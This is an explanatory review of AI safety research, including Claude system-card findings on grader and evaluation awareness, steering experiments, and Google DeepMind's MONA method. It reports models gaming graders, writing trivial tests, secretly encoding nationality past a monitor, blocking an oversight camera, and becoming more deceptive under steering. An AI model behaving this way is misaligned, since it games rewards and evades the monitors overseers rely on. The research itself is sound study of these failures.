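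Anthropic steered Mythos 5 away from this awareness to test whether it affects what the model writes. The researchers built three directions from pairs of prompts, as they had for the probes. The prompts for one direction contrasted plain coding with coding that "will be graded", and the prompts for the other two mentioned exploiting a language-model judge. The researchers subtracted each direction at every layer, weakly enough to leave output quality almost unchanged. As a control, they used the difference between "The train arrived at the station." and "The train left the station."

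They measured three habits in the high-risk environments:

- presenting minor decisions as judgement calls,
- advertising its own good conduct,
- announcing that it had followed the user's instructions.

All three became less common in the text meant for users. The part of the reward that depends on such behaviour also fell, most of all with the most specific of the three directions. The researchers saw little change in the substance of the solutions, though they didn't measure this.

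These results suggest that the model writes this way partly because it represents a judge. However, the most specific direction came from a prompt about "using a style that explicitly exploits an LLM judge", so it may also represent the style itself. Subtracting it could then remove the habits directly, whether or not the model represented a judge. The direction from the prompt that mentions only grading is less open to this objection, so its effect is more informative.

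Anthropic also looked at real coding sessions inside the company and found little grader awareness, which fits the idea that this awareness depends on something particular to the training environments. The researchers then rewrote some training prompts to look more like real requests and added parts of the software that surrounds the model in actual use. The three habits became less common and the reward fell, but NLA-measured awareness dropped only modestly, so something else in the training prompts must encourage the same habits.

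Anthropic concludes that the effects are mostly superficial and no cause for concern about the model's alignment. That seems fair for these environments, but the researchers chose to measure three habits of presentation, so it isn't surprising that they found effects there. They didn't suppress the representation in the episodes where it might have mattered more, such as those with the false `No_macro_used` marker or the deleted test. Anthropic also didn't steer the model toward grader awareness to see whether it cheated more, which it describes as the direct test of whether that awareness makes a model more exploitative.

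Suppressing evaluation awareness has had somewhat larger effects. In an early version of Mythos Preview, it modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Deception scores barely changed, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

In Opus 4.8, the increases were largest for cooperation with misuse, unprompted deception, unfaithful reasoning and leaving out important information. Often the model identified a problem in its reasoning, then went ahead anyway or didn't mention the problem in its answer. Anthropic tentatively suggests that evaluation awareness makes the model a little more honest and thorough.

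The controls cast doubt on that conclusion. Steering visibly damaged the quality of Opus 4.8's output, and the meaningless directions also increased misbehaviour, though by less. One of them reduced written mentions of being tested about as much as the real directions did. If a steered model identifies a problem and then doesn't mention it, it may be less honest when unobserved, or it may just be working badly. A fairer test would adjust the strength of each control until it damaged the output as much as the real direction, and then compare the misbehaviour.

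### Written awareness in a later model

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that activation readings again found unwritten evaluation awareness and knowing fabrication. Its main measurement of grader awareness, however, is based on what the model writes. A Claude Opus 4.8 rater read whole training episodes and looked for reasoning about a grader or reward that the prompt hadn't mentioned.

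At the start of reinforcement learning, such reasoning appeared in most long coding episodes in which the model used tools. Mythos 5.1 and the earlier Claude Opus 5 wrote about graders at similar rates on tasks from 16 environments that researchers had selected for high grader awareness.

These figures seem to conflict with the June card, in which grader awareness was almost always unwritten. Different measurement methods may explain part of the difference. The June monitor looked for references to instructions that didn't exist, while the September rater counted any reasoning about an unmentioned grader. The models and environments also differed. A written mention that one screen misses and another catches isn't hidden reasoning, so an auditor needs the exact wording of the screen before calling any reasoning unverbalised.

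Written awareness in Mythos 5.1 stayed roughly constant over training. Anthropic tracked long and short episodes separately, because longer episodes contain more mentions of graders and episode lengths changed during training. Suppose 60% of long episodes and 20% of short ones mention a grader. If the share of long episodes rises from 30% to 70%, the overall rate rises from 32% to 48% with no change in the model's tendency to think about graders.

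In environments meant to teach honesty and harmlessness, the rate was about 5% at the end of training. The Opus 4.8 figure is similar only by coincidence, because it counts unwritten awareness across training, while this one counts written reasoning in these environments. Anthropic considers awareness more worrying here because a model that thinks about the people or programs checking its values may undermine the check. A monitor can read written awareness, but that advantage may not last, because Mythos 5.1 can control what appears in its reasoning more reliably than earlier Claude models other than Mythos Preview.

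### Claude as the judge of Claude

Nearly every rate in these cards relies on a Claude model. Claude classifiers checked whether descriptions of Opus 4.8's and Mythos 5's activations concerned a grader, and a Claude rater checked Mythos 5.1's writing for the same thing. Models from one family may share blind spots, so the model under study and its judge could both classify some kind of attention to graders as ordinary diligence.

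There is a little evidence that AI judges favour models from their own family. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them, though Mythos 5.1 didn't judge the activation readings.

The striking cases from Mythos 5 could also reflect the opposite bias, toward finding discrepancies that aren't there. They came from a Claude-based investigator with access to the NLA, which was told to look for places where the activations disagreed with the written reasoning. It worked on episodes that other methods had already flagged. With hundreds of descriptions to choose from, an investigator told to find a discrepancy will probably find one. Giving it a mix of flagged and ordinary episodes, unlabeled, would show how often it reports a discrepancy where nothing is wrong.

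Probe scores are less exposed to this problem because they come from a fixed calculation rather than a judge. The agreement between probes and descriptions in the high-risk coding environments is therefore more persuasive than agreement between two Claude judges would be. People could check the descriptions by labeling a random sample without knowing which environment each came from, and a model from another developer could label the same sample. Anthropic had people review the most concerning cases from its monitoring. That can expose false alarms among those cases, but it can't correct a rate based on thousands of readings that nobody checked.

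## Strengthening a reasoning component on purpose

A developer who wants a maths model to check its intermediate results more often can train it further with a reward for correct final answers, hoping that checking will earn more reward. Steering the model toward checking while it runs is quicker and doesn't change the weights. The developer can also choose training data that encourages checking, such as worked solutions that include checks or problems that are hard to get right without them. Building the component into the network's architecture, as with the mesa-layer, usually means training a new model.

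The choice depends partly on whether the base model can already check its work. Steering might be enough if the model has this ability but rarely uses it, whereas a model without the ability has nothing to strengthen. Researchers disagree about which case is more common because they disagree about whether reinforcement learning mostly selects among kinds of reasoning the base model already has or adds new ones.

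### One try against many

The usual evidence for selection compares a model's success on a single try with its success over many. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, the chance that it succeeds at least once in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on one try will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 tries. If training raises that chance to 40%, the single-try score improves greatly, but the many-try score barely changes.

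Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared the base model Qwen3-4B with a copy they had trained by reinforcement learning on maths. They tested both on 120 problems from AIME, an American school competition. Training raised single-try accuracy from 10.3% to 19.8%. The trained model kept most of its lead up to 64 tries, but with 256 tries each model solved about 61% of the problems. Yang Yue and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025 and took it as evidence that current reinforcement learning mainly helps a model find solutions it could already reach.

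Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, ran a smaller check on 29 school maths problems. A Qwen maths model got these problems wrong when it always picked its most likely next token, but solved them after reinforcement learning. With 64 random tries, the original model also solved all 29. However, it already solved them 23.5% of the time on a single random try, so the check didn't include problems far beyond its ability.

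Scores that allow many tries can also overstate how well the weaker model reasons. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 tries about 23% of the time. The base model did much better than that, but some of its correct answers may have come from bad reasoning.

The best-known evidence that training adds something comes from longer runs. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model can solve. Du's team also saw late gains. Their model seemed to have stopped improving, but only because the training schedule had shrunk each update. When they continued training for 2,000 steps with a constant update size, the share of correct answers, ignoring format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The improvement is real, but a single-try score can't show whether the model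 found new solutions or became more reliable at old ones.

### A test with known strategies

This would be easier to settle if researchers knew which strategies a model had before reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) came close to knowing because they had taught the model the strategies. They used arithmetic in which counting returns to 0 after 10, and gave the numbers arbitrary names so that the model couldn't rely much on arithmetic it already knew.

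In one kind of problem, the task is to find the result of a series of steps. For example, starting with 4, adding 3 and multiplying by 2 gives 14, which wraps round to 3. In the other kind, the task is to find the starting number, given the steps and the result. A *forward* strategy applies the steps in order. This suits the first kind, but on the second it means carrying an unknown through every step and solving an equation at the end. A *backward* strategy suits the second kind better because it starts from the result and undoes each step.

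The researchers trained copies of a small Qwen model on solutions of two to five steps that were all forward, all backward, or a random mixture. Then they applied reinforcement learning, rewarding only the final answer. The table gives single-try accuracy on problems with six to nine steps.

| Strategies taught | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 steps | After training on 6–9 steps |
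|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both, chosen at random | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model with both strategies learned within about 40 steps to use each on the problems it suited. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this *strategy selection*, and it accounted for most of the gain. They also found *strategy improvement*, which took longer and required harder problems. The backward-only model improved from 38.9% to 96.0% at finding starting numbers but stayed at about 12% at finding results.

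No new strategy appeared, even in the forward-only model, which got only about 11% of the starting-number problems right and could have solved more by undoing the steps. Reinforcement learning also failed to teach models to chain several problems together unless they had already seen two-part chains, although Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that another study found the opposite.

This is good evidence that selection and improvement are separate processes, and that a model can improve enormously without inventing anything. It is weaker evidence about the most that reinforcement learning can achieve, because the model had only 1.5 billion weights and trained for at most 1,000 steps, far less training than Beam's 100 million attempts. The researchers consider it an open question whether new strategies would emerge with longer training.

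For someone selecting training data, the results favour showing the model varied strategies first, then rewarding it on problems harder than those it has seen. Removing examples of a strategy may not eliminate it. In *Intervention-Certified Amplification* (2026), researchers deleted every marked block of Python code from the examples used to train a small Qwen model. The model still wrote programs that were never run on 29% of maths problems, three times as often as under ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper recommends that before amplifying a behaviour, developers suppress it on matched problems to see whether accuracy rises or falls.

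Unwelcome tendencies can also grow. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) report that reward training increased a model's existing tendency to comply more when watched. They attribute the increase to traits they had implanted in the model, not to the reward training alone.

### Steering a base model to reason

If reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning it already has, then a base model should reason well once something else supplies the timing. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to build such a hybrid. They found the directions as follows:

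1. Collect the trained model's written reasoning and average its activations over each sentence.
2. Train a very small sparse autoencoder on these averages. The final versions had only 5 to 15 features, so each had to represent a broad kind of step, such as verifying a result or backtracking. A language model named the features from example sentences.
3. Run the same text through the base model and find the places where the two models prefer different next tokens. Label each place with the trained model's most active feature.
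4. For each label, train one direction that makes the base model more likely to choose the trained model's token. A small extra network learns how strongly to apply it.

The hybrid runs both the base model and the trained model on the text so far. If they predict the same next token, the hybrid uses it. If they disagree, the autoencoder identifies the kind of step the trained model is taking, and the base model generates the token with the direction for that kind of step added. For models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid steered 5% to 12% of tokens.

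The researchers measured the share of the accuracy gap between the base model and the trained model that the hybrid closed. The table shows a few of the results. The ORZ models were trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, while R1-Distill learned to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, a process called distillation. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and MATH500 is a harder set.

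| Trained model | Test | Base | Steered base | Trained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-1.5B | MATH500 | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| ORZ-32B | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| ORZ-32B | MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | MATH500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

On average, steering closed about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper reports 11% for distilled models, but its four distilled pairs average about 8.5%. Including QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, brings the average to 11%. The contrast is large either way, and it holds between models of the same size. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation adds skills that the base model lacked. They acknowledge that their method may be worse at finding directions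 for distilled models.

On the two harder tests, the hybrids for the larger models, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, closed only about half the gap, compared with the 76% reported above. The larger trained models may have learned something useful for these tests that a dozen directions can't reproduce.

A more serious limitation is that the hybrid consults the trained model before every token. The trained model decides when to steer and in which direction, and its choices were also the target in training the directions. The base model therefore never reasons well on its own here. Still, a dozen directions can't contain the answers to hundreds of maths problems, so the base model must be doing most of the mathematics. Both the kind of step and its timing clearly matter. When the researchers picked the direction at random, the hybrid closed only 20% to 28% of the gap, compared with about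 77% for the full method on the same tests. Steering at random positions closed 28% with the 32B model and made the 1.5B model slightly worse than its base.

### A gain that was mostly formatting

Steering can also reproduce a gain that has little to do with reasoning. Du and colleagues studied reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. The model had to put a correct answer inside a special wrapper so that a program could find it, and it received no reward if it solved the problem but left out the wrapper.

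The researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from 13 checkpoints together, which let them follow the same feature through training. The features that grew most responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas. Features for the objects and units in a problem weakened. About 86% of the growth happened in the first 50 steps.

They then added the directions for the growing features to the original model at different strengths. *Strict* accuracy counts only correct answers inside the wrapper, while *lenient* accuracy counts correct answers with or without it.

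| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with a wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Steered, strength 5 | 7.5% | 25.0% | 31.7% |
| Steered, strength 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Steered, strength 15 | 11.7% | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Steered, strength 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

By the strict measure, reinforcement learning more than tripled accuracy, and steering at strength 10 did slightly better. (The abstract gives the recovered share as around 80%, which is hard to reconcile with this table.) By the lenient measure, neither change was larger than the margin of error, so the model had mostly learned to put its answers where the grader could find them.

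A test score can mislead anyone who uses it to judge a reasoning component. Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy multiplied by the share of answers with a wrapper, so developers can report the two factors separately. In the 2,000-step run, strict accuracy rose by 36 percentage points, but only about 11 of those points came from the improvement in lenient accuracy.

On GSM8K, adding a few examples to the prompt raised the model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8% without reinforcement learning, close to the 76.0% that reinforcement learning achieved without examples. But on the harder MATH-500 problems, examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to only 45.2%, while reinforcement learning reached 61.4%. So formatting and prompting can't explain the whole gain from reinforcement learning on hard problems.

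### The few choices that training changes

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the trained model's token choices explained the rest of the gain. They had the base model write, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the single-try gain on the AIME problems, with an uncertainty range of 77% to 109%.

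The other 96% of the text came from the base model, but each replacement affects everything written after it. Responses grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, close to the length of the trained model's responses.

The trained model usually began with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is 35% of the trained model's gain. That figure is uncertain, because "Alright, I" gave only 11.6% and the base model's score varied by about two points between runs. The later replacements contributed more, raising accuracy from 13.2% to 18.4%.

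The important words were mostly not visible signs of reflection such as "Wait", even though the trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response and the base model only 0.3 times. Rules that inserted "Wait" at plausible places cut accuracy to 4.5%. When the researchers instead forced the word whenever it was among the base model's five most likely choices, all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. In a sample of successful responses, ordinary changes of wording made up 75% of the replacements, while opening and pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait" made up only about 2%.

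These results agree with Venhoff's that timing matters, and they rule out a simple version of the selection view. If reinforcement learning only raised the probability of answers that were already likely, then sampling more heavily from the base model's likely responses should have had a similar effect. Zhang's team tried this, and the method scored 9.6% on the 2024 AIME problems, no better than ordinary sampling, while the trained model scored 23.1%. However, the sampling method was only approximate, and more of its responses ended without an answer.

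The mixture of the two models also did better than the trained model over many tries, solving 67.5% of problems within 256 tries compared with 61.4%. This is plausibly because reinforcement learning had made the trained model's responses too similar, so its score over many tries may understate how useful its individual choices are. The mixture beat the base model by a similar amount, but the margin of error just included zero, so it isn't clear that the trained model's choices helped solve problems the base model couldn't.

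These experiments suggest that shorter reinforcement learning runs mostly change which existing skill a model uses and when, and can make a skill much more reliable. None of the experiments shows a model learning a wholly new strategy. But they used small models and modest amounts of training, so they are a poor guide to the limits of reinforcement learning at the scale of current frontier models.

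### Adding an unwanted trait during training

Developers sometimes strengthen a trait to keep the model from learning it. They use *persona vectors*, introduced in 2025, which are directions that represent character traits such as sycophancy. As Lambert describes it, an automatic procedure starts from a plain description of the trait, collects activations with and without the trait, and takes the difference between the two averages, $v$. The researchers keep the $v$ from the layer where steering has the strongest effect. They can then use it to monitor the trait, or subtract it after training to suppress the trait.

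Developers can also add $v$ while the model trains. Suppose a company fine-tunes a support assistant on conversations that contain useful product knowledge and a lot of flattery. Normally the weights would shift toward flattery, because that helps predict the conversations. If $v$ already steers the model toward flattery during training, the weights shift less in that direction. When the developers remove $v$ after training, the assistant should have the product knowledge without the flattery.

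In an idealised case, fitting the conversations takes a shift of 3 units along $v$. If steering supplies 2 of them, the weights need to learn only 1, and if it supplies all 3, they need to learn none. In a real network, the same data might teach flattery through another direction, and $v$ might contain some warmth that the company wanted the assistant to learn. The fair test is to compare the finished assistant, with steering off, against an ordinarily trained one on both flattery and product knowledge.

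The method suits traits that affect everything a model writes. It is less clear that it would work for a skill such as working out what a grader wants, which matters only at certain moments. The failed "Wait" rules suggest that a constant push can't easily replace such a skill.

### Exaggerating the difference between two checkpoints

A developer can only build a persona vector for a trait they have thought of. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks, which people write to test for risks they already know about. To find changes they did not anticipate, developers can compare two checkpoints and amplify whatever differs between them. The interpretability company Goodfire introduced this method in a 2025 post, *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, to find behaviours too rare to turn up in normal testing.

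If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the next-token probabilities of the two checkpoints, the amplified model uses

$$p_\alpha(u) \propto p_2(u)\left(\frac{p_2(u)}{p_1(u)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $u$ is a possible next token and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Imagine a choice between two words in which training raised the chance of the harmful one from 0.1% to 1%. With $\alpha = 1$ that chance becomes about 9%, and with $\alpha = 2$ about 51%. A tester would notice it within a few samples.

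Finding a behaviour in the amplified model doesn't show how common it is in the model that will be released. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates the real rate from the amplified one. Its main example is a Qwen3-8B model fine-tuned to write code that compares secret passwords securely. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, because the time that test takes can leak information. Two thousand samples typically contain no failures, and measuring the rate directly takes a few hundred thousand.

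Since they were looking for a behaviour that training had suppressed, they pushed in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model through the original and beyond. On their scale the fine-tuned model is at $\alpha = -1$ and the original at 0. At $\alpha = 4.5$, 124 of 1,024 samples failed, or about 12%. They then assumed that each step back along the scale divides the failure rate by the same factor:

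$$P(\beta) = P(\alpha)\,e^{(\beta-\alpha)s}$$

To get the slope $s$, the researchers calculate how quickly the probability of each failed sample changes with $\alpha$, then average the results. If each step divided the failure rate by 4, for example, going back 5.5 steps from 12% would give about 0.006%, or one failure in 17,000 samples.

Across 41 tests, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of a direct measurement. The method worked for rates as low as about one in 100,000 and needed people or programs to judge only about 1,000 samples. But it assumes that the factor is constant. In the password example, this assumption failed at slightly higher strengths, and the researchers admit that their success there was partly luck. Amplification can also miss some forms of failure. When the researchers reweighted the sampled failures instead of extrapolating, the estimates were more accurate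 for short expressions, which fail in only one way, but sometimes far off for longer functions, which fail in several ways.

Researchers can also exaggerate changes in the weights. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) subtracted the original weights from the weights after reinforcement learning and split each resulting matrix into separate directions of change. They added only the largest direction back to the base model, scaled up to the size of the full change. This model reached 99% of the trained model's accuracy on average. Supervised training and distillation did not produce such a simple change.

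The 99% figure compares total accuracies, so it overstates the share of the improvement. If training raised a model's accuracy from 60% to 80%, a score of 79.2% would be 99% of the trained model's accuracy but 96% of the improvement. Cai and colleagues also found that this direction moved almost in a straight line during training. They used early checkpoints to predict the final weights, which made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping over 96% of the performance.

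That shortcut strengthens everything the reward favours, including answer formatting and any attention to the grader, because all of it contributes to the same change in the weights. An auditor can use this effect. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the main direction of a weight change to isolate a behaviour that fine-tuning implanted.

### Controls for amplification experiments

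Testing a full range of strengths matters because a single setting can give almost any result. In an earlier analysis, Du and colleagues steered too strongly, measured only lenient accuracy, and concluded that steering was useless or harmful. Their later table shows a peak at strength 10 and a collapse at 20. Cai's weight direction worked best at about 0.7 of its full size. A result is more convincing if the effect grows smoothly up to a peak, and if the researchers choose the best strength using separate problems from those they report.

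**Random directions of the same size** show whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. Hanna and Ameisen's fivefold amplification of planning features passed this test. But random directions often make a model worse, so outperforming them can be easy. In Venhoff's experiment, they left the two hybrids worse than their base models by 13% and 28% of the gap. A good experiment therefore also compares the steered model with an unsteered one and with one steered with a real direction for the wrong kind of step.

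Strengthening one direction also moves the model along any directions that overlap with it. If two directions of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 10 units of the first also adds 3 units along the second. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews a proposal that this overlap is why fine-tuning on a narrow task can change behaviour on other tasks. Tests on unrelated tasks can detect such changes, and they can also show that a model has kept an ability it seemed to lose. In one of Du's runs, responses to training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 as the model learned to give only the answer in the wrapper. It still wrote solutions of normal length on new problems, so it hadn't lost the ability to reason.

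If adding a direction to the base model improves its reasoning, the direction is sufficient for that improvement. But the trained model may not use that direction, because training may have improved reasoning in another way. To find out, researchers have to remove the direction from the trained model and check whether its reasoning gets worse.

Du and colleagues found a set of arithmetic features for which the two tests gave conflicting results. Removing these features from the trained model cut lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2% and barely affected general-knowledge questions, while removing a set of formatting features had almost no effect. The trained model evidently used the arithmetic features, but adding their directions to the original model did not reproduce the gain. Holding the features at a chosen level worked better, though it added only 6 percentage points, compared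 with about 34 from reinforcement learning. The features stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model, whereas in the original model they faded as it wrote.

Venhoff's controls all altered the steered base model, so they show that the directions help that model reason, but not that the ORZ models use the directions to reason. Removing the backtracking direction from ORZ-32B when it is about to backtrack would test this directly.

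## Training on immediate approval from an overseer who looks ahead

Steering changes how strongly a model uses reasoning it already has, but a developer can also change the training signal so that some kinds of reasoning stop earning reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proposed a way to do this called *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA). MONA adjusts each step an AI agent takes using only that step's own score. An overseer includes in that score a judgement of how useful the step will be later, so that the agent keeps working toward distant goals.

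The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high total reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. Steps are usually whole replies or tool calls, which are much longer than the single tokens in Wu and colleagues' myopic training. Credit still passes freely between the tokens within a step.

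### The two training targets

Suppose the agent is in situation $s_i$ and takes action $a_i$. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

while MONA favours the action that maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

The first target adds the reward for this step to the expected rewards for all later steps up to the last one, $T$. The discount $\gamma$ can make distant rewards count for less. In the second target, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step improves the agent's prospects.

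Ordinary training can reinforce any plan that ends in a high score, even if nobody understands why the plan works. MONA reinforces a step only if it earns immediate reward or the overseer expects it to help. In practice, engineers let the agent complete whole episodes, split the recordings into steps, add the overseer's approval scores, and train on each step as if it were a complete episode.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version of this method, the agent has an incentive to influence its current situation and scores, but not later ones. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

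### A two-step example

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to speed up a slow web page. In the first step, the agent can either look for the slow database query or move a folder that the speed test uses. In the second step, it submits its changes and the speed test scores them out of 10. If the agent has moved the folder, the test loads an empty page and gives a 10 regardless of what the code does.

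The overseer doesn't know about this flaw. They give 3 points for finding the slow query and none for moving the folder, because they see no use in it. With invented numbers and no discount, the scores are:

| First step | Approval for first step | Score for second step | What ordinary training maximises | What MONA maximises in the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the slow query | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
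| Move the folder | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

An agent given ordinary training learns to move the folder, even though that training includes the overseer's approval, while an agent trained with MONA learns to look for the query. Under MONA, if the agent moves the folder by chance, the 10 points reinforce only what it did in the second step.

A developer could fix the ordinary version by giving 5 points for finding the query, but training would still favour an exploit that earned enough points later. MONA works however much the exploit gains later, as long as the overseer rates its first step below the alternative. If the overseer gave both first steps 3 points, training would favour neither, and the agent would choose according to its existing habits.

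### Three environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods used the same scores for each step, so scoring individual steps did not cause the difference in results.

**Writing tests and then code.** The model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote a program. The researchers asked a second copy of Gemini to score whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was mainly the share of the model's own tests that it passed. The researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because otherwise it was too good at these problems to learn much from training.

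With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. For a counting problem, it might test only an empty list and then write a program that always returns zero. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. Models trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on the withheld tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

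David Lindner, one of the researchers, said in a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan that trivial tests would have scored as well as thorough ones if the grader had judged only correctness. He thinks the grader also slightly preferred more thorough tests, which is probably why MONA avoided the trivial ones. He expects MONA to work without this preference, because nothing would push the model toward trivial tests, but the team didn't try it.

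**Deciding on loans.** The model summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality is

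$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

With ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, so it must have been passing information about nationality through the summary, apparently through its tone. The model wrote favourably about the finances of a Welsh teacher earning $61,468 a year with expenses of $61,113, but warned that an English teacher with the same figures had very little income left over.

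MONA reached about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. Of the three results, this is the most relevant to hidden reasoning, because the summary works much like a chain of thought that a monitor reads. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that developers who include a monitor in the reward should not train over the full episode unless they can tolerate encoded reasoning. Reflection's engineers instead avoided that combination by keeping their chain-of-thought monitor out of Beam's reward.

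**Blocking a camera.** The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a 4×4 grid. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points for any other move. The developers want the agent to push in one box, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

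The researchers set the approval by calculating how well an agent that pushes in only one box would do from each position. Such an agent gains nothing from a blocked camera, so the approval doesn't favour blocking it. Lindner acknowledges that this was cheating, because the researchers had used the correct reward to create that agent.

The researchers varied how many moves ahead the training could assign credit, from one to the full 50. With one move, which is MONA, the agent pushed in a single box, but with enough moves it learned to block the camera. Random errors in the approval made the agent less competent at short horizons, but it still did the task properly at a range of longer horizons. Lindner considers random errors fairly harmless because they are unlikely to favour the exploit, but he thinks errors with a consistent pattern could cause more trouble.

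In another test, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA made it stop. This shows that MONA can remove an exploit an agent has already learned, as well as keep an agent from discovering one.

### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging a step without seeing what it led to. Farquhar and colleagues removed this condition in the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the decision, and used that decision's score as the approval. The model being trained went back to encoding nationality, this time in a form that influenced the frozen copy.

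They describe six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the overseer judges a step | What training can still reinforce |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Steps that the overseer could make use of |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | Steps whose value the overseer can see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Exploits that the predictor foresees and the overseer doesn't notice |
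| Finishes the task in a simulator and checks the score | Steps that lead the overseer to complete an exploit unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Any exploit that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in the real environment | Everything that ordinary training reinforces |

An overseer can still put a lot of effort into deciding whether to approve a step. They could commission a research project on whether the step is wise, as long as nobody carries out the step to see what happens.

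### One replication, with little training

Heath (2026), an independent researcher, re-examined the camera game in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the data released with the original work, an ordinarily trained neural network exploited the camera in 91.5% of games, while one trained with MONA never did and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath confirmed these figures from the released data, not by repeating the training.

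The new experiments replaced the exact approval with a learned one. Heath trained one classifier to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to the exploit, then used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run, the agent never exploited the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games.

That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath points out that an agent that usually fails at the task also has little chance to exploit it. Most settings had only one run. The second classifier also learned from examples of the exploit, whereas MONA is meant to work when nobody knows what the exploit is. The experiment shows that the software works, but not whether learned approval would stay safe if the agent were trained enough to become competent.

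No comparable demonstration exists yet for realistic tasks. Lindner said in 2025 that the team had hoped to demonstrate MONA on more complex coding and multi-agent tasks, but that the agents available when they started weren't good enough to train this way.

### Approval and reward can be equivalent

Richard Ngo argued in 2020, well before MONA, that myopic training on approval has large costs and no clear safety benefit. Part of his argument is mathematical. Let $M(s,a)$ be the approval for action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $s'$ be the situation that follows. There is always an ordinary reward that leads to the same best behaviour:

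$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

The second term subtracts the best approval available at the next step. In the web page example, finding the query would get 3 − 6 = −3, then 6, for a total of 3. Moving the folder would get 0 − 10 = −10, then 10, for a total of 0. An ordinary learner with these rewards would also look for the query, because the subtraction cancels whatever the first step gains later.

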